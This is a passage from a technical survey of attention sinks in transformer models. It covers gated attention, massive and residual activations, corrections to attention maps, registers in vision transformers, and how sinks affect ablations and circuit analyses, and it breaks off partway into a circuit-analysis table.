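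The standard and gated models differed most when the researchers extended the context beyond its training length. On RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts, the standard model scored 79.5 and the gated model 79.8 at 32,000 tokens. The researchers then adjusted the position encoding to extend both models to 128,000 tokens without further training. At that length, the standard model scored 31.7 and the gated model 58.8. Sinks therefore seem harmless at the lengths a model was trained for. Qiu, Wang and colleagues suggest that a sink adapts poorly when the position encoding changes, but they offer no proof.

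### What a gate must be able to do

The weaker gates in the table show that a replacement for the sink must let a head reduce its output to near zero. A gate limited to factors between 0.5 and 1 can at most halve a head's output, and it leaves the first token with almost as much attention as before. It still brings nearly half of the perplexity gain, so the benefits of nonlinearity and the disappearance of sinks are separate effects.

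Sun, Canziani and colleagues varied the gate's input in their 7-billion-parameter models. Without a gate, the sink rate was 46.0% and the perplexity was 10.1.

| What sets the gate | Sink rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Current vector, one factor per coordinate | 4.5% | 10.0 |
| Current vector, one factor per head | 6.4% | 10.1 |
| Current vector, one factor for all heads | 31.2% | 10.2 |
| Token embedding only | 31.1% | 10.0 |
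| Position only | 41.1% | 10.1 |
| Nothing (fixed factors) | 41.3–44.3% | 10.1–10.2 |

The two groups used different models and measures of sinks, but their results agree closely. The sink nearly disappears only if each head has its own gate, the gate responds to the current residual stream, and its factors can approach zero. An implicit gate with a null sink has all three properties.

Gates on the value vectors fail for a related reason. Each gate depends on the attended token, so it shortens that token's value vector equally for every later position and can't suppress it for only some of them.

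The fixed gates are also relevant to the over-mixing account. If less mixing overall were enough, a model could shrink its output matrices by a constant factor and would not need a sink. Standard models can already do this, but they form sinks anyway. They seem to need a way to reduce a head's output at some positions without changing it at others.

### Removing massive activations while sinks remain

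Changing the normalization separates sinks from massive activations. Standard models normalize the input of each attention and feed-forward block but not its output, so a block can add values of any size to the residual stream. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tried three alternatives:

| Normalization | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input of each block (standard) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
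| Input and output ("sandwich") | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich, with inputs normalized only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Dynamic Tanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

Dynamic Tanh replaces normalization with a bounded function that acts on each coordinate separately. A huge value in one coordinate therefore doesn't shrink the others, so it can't produce the nearly constant input that makes keys easy to match in standard models. The first token still becomes a sink, more often than in any of the other three models. It is not known how models with Dynamic Tanh mark the first token.

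Value gates had a similar effect in the 15-billion-parameter models. The largest activation fell by almost nine tenths, while the first token's share of attention fell from 47% to 30%, although Qiu, Wang and colleagues write that these gates do not reduce it. Both groups conclude that sinks do not require massive activations, and these retrained models are stronger evidence for that than observations of finished models could be. Developers do not have to remove the sinks to get small activations, which make a model easier to run at low numerical precision.

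### Outliers as rescaling factors

Qiu, Huang and colleagues explain sinks and large activations in the same way. Normalization divides by a total, so one very large entry makes all the others smaller. In softmax, the large entry is the sink's score, which reduces the other tokens' weights. When the residual stream is normalized, the large entry is an extreme coordinate.

Suppose a vector has 4,096 coordinates of size 1, which normalization leaves unchanged. If one coordinate grows to 64, the vector's squared length doubles, and normalization shrinks that coordinate to about 45 and the others to 0.71. A learned weight then multiplies each coordinate. In one model, the weight at the outlier coordinate was as low as 0.004, which would reduce the 45 to 0.18. The outlier shrinks the other coordinates but contributes little itself, just as a null sink receives most of the attention and contributes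 almost nothing to the output.

Many of these extreme coordinates are large at most tokens and always in the same few dimensions, so they are not massive activations. Qiu, Huang and colleagues call them residual sinks. They persist in gpt-oss, which has learned sink scores, and in Qwen3-Next, whose gates weaken its attention sinks. Models therefore still need to rescale the residual stream when the attention sink is replaced.

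The researchers tested the idea by capping residual stream values during training. The standard 2-billion-parameter model failed to train with a cap of 100. With a cap of 1,000 it trained, but its loss spiked often and ended at 1.970, compared with 1.964 without a cap. With gated attention, the model could do almost entirely without large values. It trained even with a cap of 10 and ended at a loss of 1.960, close to the 1.957 it reached without a cap.

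Replacing the usual nonlinear function in the feed-forward blocks with a bounded one reduced the largest activation from about 6,000 to 1,300 but raised the loss from 1.964 to 1.975. In gated models, the loss was slightly lower with the bounded function (1.955) than with the usual one (1.957). The differences are small, but they also suggest that making outliers harder to produce harms a model less if it has another way to rescale.

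Adding explicit rescaling to the residual stream further reduced both the largest activation and the loss. A learned scaling vector before each normalization step lowered the gated model's largest activation from 2,800 to 640 and its loss to 1.954. A small gate after each normalization step lowered the activation to 430 and the loss to 1.951. In models with about 24 billion parameters that already had gated attention, adding these gates raised the average score over 11 benchmarks from 52.7 to 54.8.

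These results support the view that outliers are useful in the standard design, but a hard cap is a crude test. When a value reaches the cap, small changes to the value before capping no longer affect the loss, so training loses its usual signal for correcting it. The sandwich models of Sun, Canziani and colleagues show that small activations are not harmful in themselves. One of them predicted as well as the standard model although its activations never exceeded 92, which is below the cap at which the other group's training failed. Choosing a design that does not produce outliers is therefore much less risky than capping them in a model that relies on them.

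Explicit gates also help models without normalization. In the Dynamic Tanh models of Qiu, Huang and colleagues, gated attention lowered the loss from 2.216 to 2.041, and adding a gate after each Dynamic Tanh step lowered it further to 1.969, close to the standard model's 1.964. The size of this improvement suggests that the lack of rescaling hurt performance in their setup, though Sun and Canziani's group saw no such effect in theirs.

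### What gating changes inside a model

Kim, Shin and Park (2026) argue in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* that a gate does more than shrink all attention outputs, which could by itself make sinks disappear. If many positions attend to one token, the head outputs at these positions share a component whose strength varies across positions with the attention weights. This produces a dominant direction in the covariance between positions. Kim et al. compared the attention outputs of a gated 1-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after the gate, on 16 texts of 512 tokens.

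The gate kept 4.7% of the squared length along directions closely aligned with heavily attended tokens and 4.4% along weakly aligned directions, so by this measure it shrank both by about the same amount. A difference appeared only after the researchers put every coordinate on the same scale. The gate then preserved 74% of the variation along closely aligned directions and 94.5% along weakly aligned ones.

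Replacing each gate with the average of its factors raised the two figures to 95.7% and 99.0%. The selective part of the effect therefore depends on gates that treat coordinates differently. But a gate with one factor per head removes sinks almost as well, so this selectivity is unlikely to be the main reason sinks disappear.

The effect on training gradients is a better candidate. Let $g_i$ be the vector of gate factors at position *i*, and $\delta_i$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the gated output. The gradient that reaches the value vector of a sink *s* is

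$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v_s} = \sum_{i \ge s} \alpha_{is} \, (g_i \odot \delta_i)$$

In a standard model, every position that attends to the sink adds its full gradient to this sum. A closed gate blocks that contribution even if the attention weight is high. Kim and colleagues confirmed this in the Qwen model by recalculating the sum without the gates while holding the attention weights and incoming gradients fixed. The first token's gradient was far smaller with the gates than without them in every layer.

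By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is $(g_i \odot \delta_i) \cdot v_j$, which also vanishes when the gate is closed. At a position where a head's output isn't needed, the closed gate already keeps that output close to zero, so training doesn't push attention towards a harmless token. The feedback that Guo and colleagues described, in which a sink gains attention as its value vector shrinks, therefore cannot start.

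Kim and colleagues also trained two models with the 410-million-parameter Pythia architecture, one with gates and one without. Gates cut average attention to the first token from 8.4% to 1.3%. The gradient at the first token's value vector fell from 25 times the average for other tokens to 6 times, and the largest activation fell from 320 to 67. The researchers suggest that attention sinks concentrate gradients, which then lead to massive activations, and that the gate interrupts this chain. However, the three measures fell together, so the result does not show which caused which, and the sinks in the ungated model were already weak.

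### Gates in vision transformers

Removing null sinks does not necessarily make attention less concentrated. In the vision transformers that Fesser and colleagues trained, gating removed the null sinks, which had averaged 0.25 per image, but increased broadcast sinks from 0.09 to 3.80 per image.

The researchers then gave each layer a separate global pathway for shared information. This pathway takes a weighted average over all tokens and adds the result to each token through a gate. The average has no position of its own, so no token can attend to it. The researchers also penalised attention during training for adding the same thing to all tokens.

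Giving a model an alternative to a working sink is not enough to remove the sink. On the artificial broadcast task, the pathway alone changed nothing, and one token still received 91% of the attention in the second layer. When the penalty was added as well, the highest share fell to 6% in both layers, the error stayed about the same, and the message travelled through the pathway.

| Vision transformer | Broadcast sinks per image | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20K | Pascal VOC |
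|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.09 | 60.2% | 0.212 | 0.601 |
| Gated attention | 3.80 | 61.0% | 0.216 | 0.595 |
| Global pathway and penalty | 0.04 | 54.9% | 0.181 | 0.527 |
| All three | 0.53 | 60.6% | 0.217 | 0.610 |

ImageNet tests whether a model can name the main object in an image, and the last two columns are segmentation scores. The model with the fewest broadcast sinks performed worst, while the model with the most did about as well as the standard one, so the number of sinks is a poor indicator of a model's quality. The model with the pathway and penalty but no gates may have done poorly because the penalty suppressed useful updates or because it made training harder.

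Fesser and colleagues interpret the rise to 3.80 as a shift of shared computation towards broadcast sinks. A simpler possibility is that at least some of these sinks are no-ops that look like broadcasts. A gated head can attend to an ordinary token with a long value vector and close its gate, so that nothing reaches the residual stream. Setting each sink's value vector to zero in the gated model would show how many of them pass something on.

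The sink rates and attention shares reported for gated language models cover only the first token, so they too could miss attention that has moved to other tokens. Qiu, Wang and colleagues found that, in the final layer of the 15-billion-parameter model, the gate strengthened an existing tendency to attend to individual tokens.

### Can a model do without switching heads off?

Models can clearly do without heavy attention to one meaningless token, but they appear to need some way to switch a head off or scale it down. Every well-performing design without sinks provides one, even those with no explicit gate. A constant in the softmax denominator or a null key can absorb attention weight that would otherwise go to the tokens, while sigmoid and ReLU weights can all be small at once. When sigmoid weights were again required to sum to one, the sinks returned.

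This is strong evidence about what sinks do, but weaker evidence that models need that function. A direct test would have to remove both the sink and every substitute for it. Apart from Ran-Milo's proof for an artificial task, only a few results come close to such a test, and each can be explained another way.

Very small heads form few sinks, and models that use them predict worse. In the models of Sun, Canziani and colleagues, perplexity rose from 10.1 to 11.3 when each head had 8 dimensions instead of 128. Shrinking the heads greatly reduces total attention capacity, but perplexity was still 10.7 when the researchers compensated by using 512 heads. The worse predictions fit the idea that heads need a way to do nothing, but small heads are also worse at finding relevant tokens.

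The same group trained some models only on predictions far into the text. These models had no gates and low sink rates, yet some predicted as well as the standard model. They may contradict the idea, but their sink rates were measured over the first 64 positions, where they never learned to predict. Measuring their attention at later positions would settle the question.

The ungated model that rescales every head's output to a fixed length predicted better than the standard model, even though a short value vector cannot keep a head's output small when the rescaling restores its length. Its heads could still add nothing to the residual stream if a sink had a long value vector in a direction that the output matrix maps to zero, so that the rescaled output pointed in that direction. If its heads do not do this, the model would show that a transformer can predict well even when its heads always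 have to add something.

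## Correcting attention maps

An attention map shows how a head divides its attention, usually as a shaded grid with one row for each query and one column for each token. The raw weights are enough to show where the head attends, even when a sink receives most of the attention. Most people who read these maps want to know more, such as which tokens the head copies from or which tokens affect the model's answer. The first depends on the value vectors as well as the weights, and the second also depends on what later layers do with the head's output.

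Researchers correct maps for sinks in several ways, and each way relies on an assumption about what the sink passes on.

### Deleting the sink's column

The simplest correction is to leave out the sink, as Vig and Belinkov did in 2019 when they excluded "null attention" from their analysis of GPT-2. This assumes the sink contributes almost nothing to the head's output. Many researchers then rescale the remaining weights to sum to one again, which makes faint patterns easier to see. Rescaling also assumes the amount of attention the sink took doesn't matter.

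Suppose a head can attend to a sink and two other tokens, A and B, whose value vectors both have length 10. The table shows two queries under different corrections, with the numbers in the order sink, A, B.

| What the map shows | Query 1 | Query 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.90, 0.06, 0.04 | 0.10, 0.54, 0.36 |
| Sink deleted | –, 0.06, 0.04 | –, 0.54, 0.36 |
| Sink deleted, rest renormalised | –, 0.6, 0.4 | –, 0.6, 0.4 |
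| Weight times value norm, sink value zero | 0, 0.6, 0.4 | 0, 5.4, 3.6 |
| Weight times value norm, sink value of length 10 | 9.0, 0.6, 0.4 | 1.0, 5.4, 3.6 |

After renormalisation the two queries look identical, although the head moves nine times as much content from A and B for query 2. Renormalising removes the implicit gate, which is 0.10 for query 1 and 0.90 for query 2. Deleting the sink without renormalising keeps this difference, provided that both maps use the same colour scale. Software that scales the colours to the largest value in each map hides the difference, as renormalising does.

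In the last row, the sink's value vector is as long as the others, and deleting the sink hides 90% of the summed contribution for query 1. The corrected map makes the head appear to copy mainly from A, but the head mostly adds the sink's vector.

Deleting the sink can be unsafe even when its value vector is short, because a large attention weight can make up for the short length. Mudarisov and colleagues found relative lengths of 5% to 30% for first tokens. At those lengths, the sink would contribute between 0.45 and 2.7 for query 1, compared with 1.0 for A and B together. At the upper end, deleting it would hide most of the summed contribution.

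### Renormalising in practice

Renormalisation does no harm when the aim is only to compare how much attention a head gives the other tokens. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it for such a comparison. Direct preference optimization trains a language model on pairs of answers, one better than the other, and normally gives every token equal weight. The paper's method asks the model which answer is better, then uses the last layer's attention from its verdict to set each token's weight.

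In one Llama 3 model, the first token of an answer received 12.6% of the attention and the second only 3.4%. The researchers therefore reset the first token's weight to the average and rescaled the others to fill the remainder. Their justification was that, when they looked through their data, answers usually opened with unimportant phrases.

That check doesn't establish that the token passes on nothing. The first token of an answer comes after the instructions and the question, so its value vector may contain information about them, whatever the word is. The method improved the trained models on three benchmarks, so the weights are useful for training, but this doesn't show that they measure what the heads pass on.

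Huang and colleagues average the weights over all heads before rescaling them, and the order affects the result. Suppose one head gives the sink a weight of 0.90, token A 0.09 and token B 0.01, and another gives them 0.10, 0.09 and 0.81. Averaging first and then rescaling without the sink gives A 18% and B 82%. Rescaling each head first gives both tokens 50%, because the head that puts 90% of its weight on the sink then counts as much as the one that puts 10% there.

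### Weighting by what each token passes on

A different correction keeps the sink in the map but shows how much each token contributes. As Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed, the map can show the length of each weighted vector in place of the weight:

$$\|\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\|, \qquad f(x) = (x W_V + b_V) W_O$$

Here $W_V$ and $b_V$ produce the value vector, and $W_O$ is the head's part of the output matrix. Including $W_O$ matters because this matrix can shrink a long value vector to almost nothing before the vector reaches the residual stream.

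Kobayashi and colleagues applied this measure to BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. The separator [SEP] had very large attention weights but contributed little. Its weight and the length of its transformed vector had a rank correlation of −0.69, so more attention to [SEP] tended to go with a shorter vector. The correlation was −0.34 for [CLS], −0.25 for commas and full stops, and only −0.06 for all other tokens.

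They took this as support for the no-op account. It is more direct evidence than the small gradients Clark and colleagues measured, which could have had other causes. It shows that the contribution is small, but not that BERT would work equally well without it.

The measure also changes how a map shows ordinary words. In BERT, common words had shorter transformed vectors than rare ones, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between a word's frequency rank and its vector's length. Attention weights had almost no correlation with frequency rank (0.06). A raw map of BERT's attention therefore overstates the contribution of common words as well as sinks.

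Researchers rarely know what a correct attention map should look like, but they can partially check one in translation, because people can mark which words in two sentences correspond. In a German-to-English system, Kobayashi and colleagues recovered these word pairs more accurately from the lengths of the weighted vectors than from the attention weights alone.

### Taking direction into account

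Weighting by length assumes that vectors do not cancel each other. If two tokens contribute vectors of length 5 in opposite directions, both look important although together they add nothing. Cunningham and Muça Cirone account for this with a contribution weight, which measures how far each weighted vector points along the output:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{o_i \cdot (\alpha_{ij} \tilde{v}_j)}{\|o_i\|^2}$$

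Here $\tilde{v}_j$ is the value vector after multiplication by the output matrix, and $o_i$ is the sum of the weighted vectors. The contribution weights add up to one, and a token whose weighted vector points against the output has a negative contribution weight.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the first token averaged 0.708 by attention weight, 0.159 when weighted by value norm and 0.142 by contribution. The paper lists the same numbers for the 3-billion-parameter model, so one of the two rows may be a copying error. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.632, 0.147 and 0.243, so contribution, which takes direction into account, doesn't always make the sink look less important than value-norm weighting does.

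To test the measures, Cunningham and Muça Cirone ranked the tokens in each layer by each measure, set the value vectors of the highest-ranked tokens to zero and recorded how much perplexity rose. A better measure should produce a larger rise. Contribution weights produced the largest rise in all four models tested, and most of the improvement came from accounting for direction.

This comparison excluded the sinks. When the researchers also allowed sinks to be removed, the ranking by raw attention selected them early and the models collapsed at once. Cunningham and Muça Cirone see this as a failure of attention weights, which wrongly rank sinks as the most critical tokens. By their own test, however, the collapse supports the raw weights, because removing the sinks did the most damage. A token can add little to a head's output and still matter greatly to the model, so a map of contributions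 cannot replace an intervention.

Contribution weights can also hide whether a head is switched off. With a null sink, closing the gate shrinks the whole output without changing its direction, so each token's share stays the same. In the example, A and B would get the same contribution weights within a single head for both queries. Cunningham and Muça Cirone also define a version that compares each token with the combined output of all heads in the layer, which gives small values to a nearly closed head. Anyone using the single-head version should also report the length of the head's output.

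### Keeping the sink's share

Researchers who delete a null sink from an attention map can still report its share of attention separately, as a measure of how inactive the head is. A share of 0.90 means that only a tenth of the attention goes to tokens that contribute to the head's output. This measure works only if the sink is null in that head, and shares should be compared only between texts of similar length, because the sink's share tends to fall as the text grows.

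The share can also help identify what a head does. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied vision-language models, in which an image encoder turns a picture into tokens that a language model reads together with the text. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the words of a question and its answer all attended to the same few background patches. These patches had massive activations in the same coordinates as BOS. Blocking the text's attention to them had little effect on performance, but blocking its attention to the same number of random image tokens lowered performance considerably.

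Kang and colleagues therefore measure what proportion of a head's attention to the image goes to tokens other than sinks. In their examples, heads with a high proportion focus on the relevant object, while heads with a low proportion have scattered attention.

*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* gives stronger support for using the sink's share in this way. Its test images contain a small target object that fills about 0.3% of the picture, so the target would get about 0.3% of a head's image attention if that attention were spread evenly. Heads that gave sinks less than half of their image attention gave the target 10 to 30 times this even share. Heads that gave sinks 80% gave the target only a tenth of its even share, although the remaining 20% would have been enough to give it more than 50 times that share.

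### Removing sinks from an image map

The same study also tested whether the map can be cleaned without changing the model's answers. The researchers identified visual sinks by their keys, which point in nearly the same direction as the key of the text sink. The text sink is the text token that receives the most attention. They then moved each visual sink's key along that direction until it was typical of the image tokens, and left all queries and values unchanged.

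The table covers the seven models with strong visual sinks. It shows how often the most attended image token lay on the target, what share of the question's attention went to the text sink, and how many answers were correct, each before and after the edit. KL divergence measures how much the edit changed the probabilities for the first word of the answer, and 0 means no change.

| Model | Top image token on target | Share of text sink | Correct answers | KL divergence |
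|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% → 47% | 57% → 67% | 73% → 73% | 0.004 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0% → 41% | 54% → 68% | 73% → 73% | 0.003 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0% → 72% | 44% → 65% | 71% → 68% | 0.001 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0% → 16% | 40% → 51% | 50% → 50% | 0.002 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 1% → 0% | – | 68% → 65% | 0.531 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0% → 0% | – | 44% → 44% | 0.031 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0% → 0% | – | 39% → 36% | 0.132 |

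In the first four models, the attention map changed greatly but the answers barely changed. The target rose in the ranking only because the sinks no longer outranked it. The attention it received stayed about the same, and the attention the sinks had held went to the text sink.

These visual sinks behave like extra copies of the text sink. In the layers where they were strongest, they held 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the length of the attention output. Their value vectors were less than a tenth as long as those of typical image tokens and pointed in a similar direction to the text sink's. Which of these sinks gets the attention therefore makes little difference to the output.

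Gemma 4 is the exception. Most of its layers can attend only to a limited window of recent tokens, and the text sink is too far back to be in the question's window. A few image tokens act as sinks instead, but their value vectors have ordinary length. In the layers where these sinks were strongest, their contribution was 1.0 to 1.2 times as long as the whole attention output, since other tokens partly cancelled it. Deleting such a sink from the map would hide most of what the layer adds.

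When the researchers shrank the images so that the whole prompt fitted in the window, the text before the image received 37% to 49% of the attention from the question, and attention to the strongest image token fell by at least two thirds. This supports the idea that Gemma's image sinks substitute for text outside the window, although shrinking the images also removed detail.

Deleting columns based on high attention alone can remove tokens that lie on the target. In InternVL3-8B, which has hardly any visual sinks, 85% of the image tokens that received more than 100 times an even share of attention were on the target. Deleting all tokens above that threshold lowered the proportion of images whose top token was on the target from 62% to 50%, averaged over the upper half of the layers. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the same deletion raised this proportion from 0% to 20%, but editing the keys raised it to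 45%.

The key edit can go wrong too. In Qwen3-VL-2B, another model with few sinks, it moved the keys of ordinary tokens in an early layer and created a new sink, which lowered accuracy from 68% to 61%. Limiting the edit to the upper three quarters of the layers raised accuracy to 65%, close to the 66% that the unedited model scored in a second run.

A cleaned map is useful even when the answers stay the same, because other methods use it to find the relevant part of an image. When a model became uncertain, the researchers had it reread an enlarged crop of the region it attended to most. Across 28 combinations of model and benchmark, crops from the cleaned map raised accuracy by 4.1 points on average, compared with 2.9 for crops from the raw map. For Qwen3-VL-8B on the images with marked targets, the raw map's crop missed the target 78% of the time, compared with 10% for the cleaned map's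 crop. The researchers edited the keys only in a separate run that produced the map, so the sinks were still present when the model wrote its answer.

### Redistributing attention changes the model

Kang and colleagues move attention from sinks to other image tokens while the model is answering. In selected heads, they take 60% of the attention on all sinks, including those in the text, and share it among the non-sink image tokens in proportion to their existing weights.

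If A and B in the earlier example are image tokens, redistribution raises their combined weight from 0.10 to 0.64 for query 1, but only from 0.90 to 0.96 for query 2. It therefore most affects heads that are nearly off, and it opens their gates.

This is why the choice of heads matters so much. When Kang and colleagues applied the method only to heads that focus on the image, LLaVA-1.5-7B improved from 62.0 to 63.5 on GQA, which asks questions about images, and from 31.1 to 33.7 on the broader test MM-Vet. When they applied it to all heads, the model could no longer produce answers and scored zero on all three benchmarks. The no-op account predicts this kind of damage, because the method forced heads that should add nothing to add image content.

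*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* tested a similar redistribution in Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B. Attention to the target rose to as much as 2.6 times its former level in Qwen and doubled or tripled in InternVL, but accuracy stayed about the same. Even redistributing attention in all heads did not break these models. One likely reason is that the method took attention only from sinks within the image and only during prompt processing, whereas Kang and colleagues also took it from the text sink and continued during answer generation.

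Increasing attention to the right part of an image can still help. *SAGE* (Song and Yoo, 2026) uses a separate vision model such as CLIP to choose a region of the image, then adds 5 to the attention scores of the tokens inside it and subtracts 2 from those of the other image tokens. This multiplies the attention weight of a token inside the region, relative to one outside, by about 1,100.

With this change in a single layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, accuracy rose from 44.0% to 54.6% on TextVQA, which asks about text in images, and from 57.1% to 62.3% on GQA. The gains on the other benchmarks were small. Accuracy with a random region of the same size was 43.1% on TextVQA and 57.0% on GQA, so the benefit depended on choosing the right region.

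The separate vision model supplies information about where to look that the language model may have lacked, so the result does not show that sinks had been keeping attention off the target. Song and Yoo have not tested whether suppressing the sink tokens themselves would add anything.

### Registers

Adding registers to a model, extra input tokens that can act as sinks in place of image patches, also produces cleaner attention maps. Darcet and colleagues trained DeiT-III, OpenCLIP and DINOv2 with and without registers, and found far fewer stray peaks in the last layer's attention maps when the models had registers. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the work with more models, including smaller ones. They confirmed several of the original claims but found that some do not hold for every model.

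*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to add a register to a model after training, since retraining a large model is expensive. The paper traces the outlier patches in an OpenCLIP model to a few neurons in the feed-forward blocks, fewer than ten of which stood out in the layer where the outliers appear. The method adds an empty token to the input, copies each of these neurons' highest activation to that token, and sets the neuron's activation to zero at every other token. The outlier then forms at the new token and the patches stay normal.

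The model depends on having the outlier somewhere, so removing the cause of a sink does much more harm than moving the sink to a register. When Jiang and colleagues set the neurons to zero without adding a register, ImageNet classification accuracy fell by about 20%. With the register, it stayed at 71.3%.

A cleaner attention map doesn't always mark objects more accurately. Jiang and colleagues turned attention maps into outlines of the main object and measured their overlap with its true shape. DINOv2 scored 38.3 without registers, 38.9 with the added register and 33.9 with trained registers, although the trained version labelled more pixels correctly. For OpenCLIP, the added register raised the overlap from 34.7 to 40.0 but slightly lowered the share of correct pixels.

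Registers also affect what the image patches contain. The researchers tested CLIP on pictures of objects with a misleading word written on them, and it chose the written label in 50.5% of cases. When they moved the outliers onto the patches containing the word, this fell to 7.5%, about the same as when they covered the word. Turning a patch into a sink evidently erases its local content. Moving the sink to a register lets the patch keep that content, whereas deleting a column from a finished attention map cannot restore it.

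In a vision-language model, a register in the image encoder can only remove sinks that form there. Adding one to LLaVA-Llama-3-8B's encoder made the language model's attention to the image easier to interpret and left the average score over eight benchmarks unchanged at 46.2. But visual sinks received 2% of the image attention in InternVL3-8B and 24% in InternVL3.5-8B, even though the two models share an image encoder. Most of the sinks in InternVL3.5-8B must therefore depend on its language model, so an encoder register would probably not remove them.

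A map that shows only the image patches omits the registers' columns, so it relies on the same assumptions as deletion. Some register sinks have value vectors of normal length, and a map without them does not show what they add to the output.

### Which correction fits which sink

Before choosing a correction, one has to find out what kind of sink the head has. This can be done by setting the sink's value vector to zero and by replacing it with the sink's value vector from another input. The last two corrections in the table change the model as well as the attention map.

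| Correction | Null sink | Constant sink | Content sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the column | Suitable; the remaining weights still show how far the head is on | Hides a fixed vector that the model may need | Hides information about the input |
| Delete and renormalise | Suitable for comparing the other tokens within one query; hides how far the head is off | Also hides the fixed vector | Credits other tokens with the sink's share |
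| Weight by value norm | Makes the sink fade, as it should | Shows a large contribution, but not that it is the same for every input | Shows a large contribution, but not what it contains |
| Weight by contribution | Gives the sink almost nothing; use the version for all heads to see whether the head is on | Also shows whether the sink adds to the output or opposes it | Also shows whether the sink adds to the output or opposes it |
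| Report the sink's share | Measures how far the head is off | Measures how much of the fixed vector the head adds | Measures how strongly a position reads from the sink |
| Redistribute its attention | Makes the head add content it had held back | Also removes part of the fixed vector | Also removes part of the sink's information |
| Move the sink to a register | Cleans the patches and lets heads stay off | Cleans the patches; the register must supply the fixed vector | Cleans the patches; the register must carry the information |

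## Correcting ablations, circuit analyses and vocabulary projections

A badly corrected attention map misleads its reader but does not change the model. An ablation removes or replaces part of the model to see how its output changes, so mishandling the sink changes the behaviour under study. The same risk arises when researchers search for the parts of a network that produce a behaviour, or translate the network's internal vectors into words or features.

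### Five ways to take out a sink

Suppose a head attends to its sink with weight $\alpha$, and the sink's value vector is $v_s$. Let $m$ be the average of the other tokens' value vectors, weighted by their relative attention. The head then outputs $\alpha v_s + (1-\alpha)m$, and each intervention changes this sum differently.

| Intervention | Output of the head afterwards | What a large effect suggests |
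|---|---|---|
| Drop BOS from the prompt | Every head in every layer computes something new | The model relies on BOS in some way |
| Block attention to the sink | $m$ | The head needs the sink to absorb attention, or needs its vector |
| Set the sink's value to zero | $(1-\alpha)m$ | Later layers need the vector that the sink adds |
| Use an average sink value | $\alpha \bar{v}_s + (1-\alpha)m$ | The sink's vector differs between inputs, and the difference matters |
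| Use the value from another input | $\alpha v_s' + (1-\alpha)m$ | The same, especially if the behaviour shifts towards the other input |

Blocking attention to the sink removes it from the softmax denominator, which multiplies every other weight by 1/(1 − α), where α is the sink's share of the attention. If α is 0.9, the head moves ten times as much from the other tokens. The factor is 100 when α is 0.99 and 1.1 when α is 0.1. Most of the damage from blocking therefore occurs at positions where the head was contributing almost nothing.

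Blocking and zeroing produce outputs that differ only in length. Running both on the same head shows how much of the harm comes from the tenfold increase and how much from losing the sink's vector. Some code sets the sink's attention weight to zero after softmax and leaves the other weights unchanged. This is equivalent to zeroing the value, even if the researcher calls it blocking, so a description of the experiment should state whether the mask is applied before or after softmax.

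Dropping BOS is the least specific of the five. It disrupts a model that always saw BOS during training, and in other models the sink may move to the new first token. The attention pattern needs rechecking after BOS is removed.

The last two interventions can show no effect even when the model depends on the sink. With a causal mask and BOS always first, the average and the donor's vector are identical to the original, so the replacement changes nothing. If texts open with different words, the replacement still usually changes little, because normalization makes the sink vectors nearly alike, as Sun, Canziani and colleagues found.

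Replacing a sink's value vector is informative when the sink could hold content, such as a later token or an image patch. Fesser and colleagues found that replacing the value vector of a null sink in a vision transformer with an average sink value, or with one from another image, changed the final patch vectors very little. The average has to come from sink positions because an average over all tokens is much closer to an ordinary value vector, and putting an ordinary vector in a null sink was disruptive in the same experiments.

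### Replacing the value or the whole vector

Researchers often replace the whole residual stream vector at a position instead of the value vector in one head. This also changes the sink's key, and therefore the attention the sink receives in later layers.

An experiment that gives BOS some content shows how large this side effect can be. In *BOS Summary*, Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) lifted the causal mask for BOS in a single layer while the model read the prompt, so that BOS could attend to the whole input and its vector depended on the prompt. By comparing this vector with the average vectors of 500 prompts, they could identify the right prompt in up to 68% of cases in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 97% in Qwen3-VL-8B.

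Later layers also attended less to BOS, although the edit left the mask of every other token unchanged. The drop ranged from 2 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B to 52 in Qwen3-VL. The method raised average accuracy on reasoning and question-answering benchmarks, but Zhu and colleagues could not tell how much of the benefit came from the new content and how much from the redistributed attention. Llama had the smallest shift in attention but one of the larger gains.

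This result differs from the earlier experiment on models for video and sound, where lifting the mask at the sinks hardly changed the heads' output. The studies used different models and edited different layers, so the strength of the effect may depend on both. To isolate what a sink passes on, a researcher should replace its value vectors but leave its keys, and therefore the attention weights, unchanged.

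### Sink heads in a circuit diagram

A circuit is a set of connections between heads and feed-forward blocks that reproduces most of a model's behaviour on a task. Circuit diagrams are easier to read without the many heads that mostly attend to BOS. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) measured what a circuit loses without those heads.

Their task was to copy a token. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten distractors and then the same five words again, and the model had to predict the target. The researchers used ACDC, an algorithm that tests connections one by one. It replaces each connection's signal with the one from a corrupted prompt, in which the five repeated words are random, and deletes the connection if the model's prediction barely changes. The remaining circuits contained about 12% of all connections in Pythia-160M and 4%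 in Pythia-410M.

The researchers then removed every connection in the circuit that belonged to a BOS-sink head, and for comparison removed the same number of random connections. The table shows the accuracy of the remaining circuit, averaged over sets of words with different frequencies.

| Model | Full circuit | Without BOS-sink edges | Without as many random edges |
|---|---|---|---|
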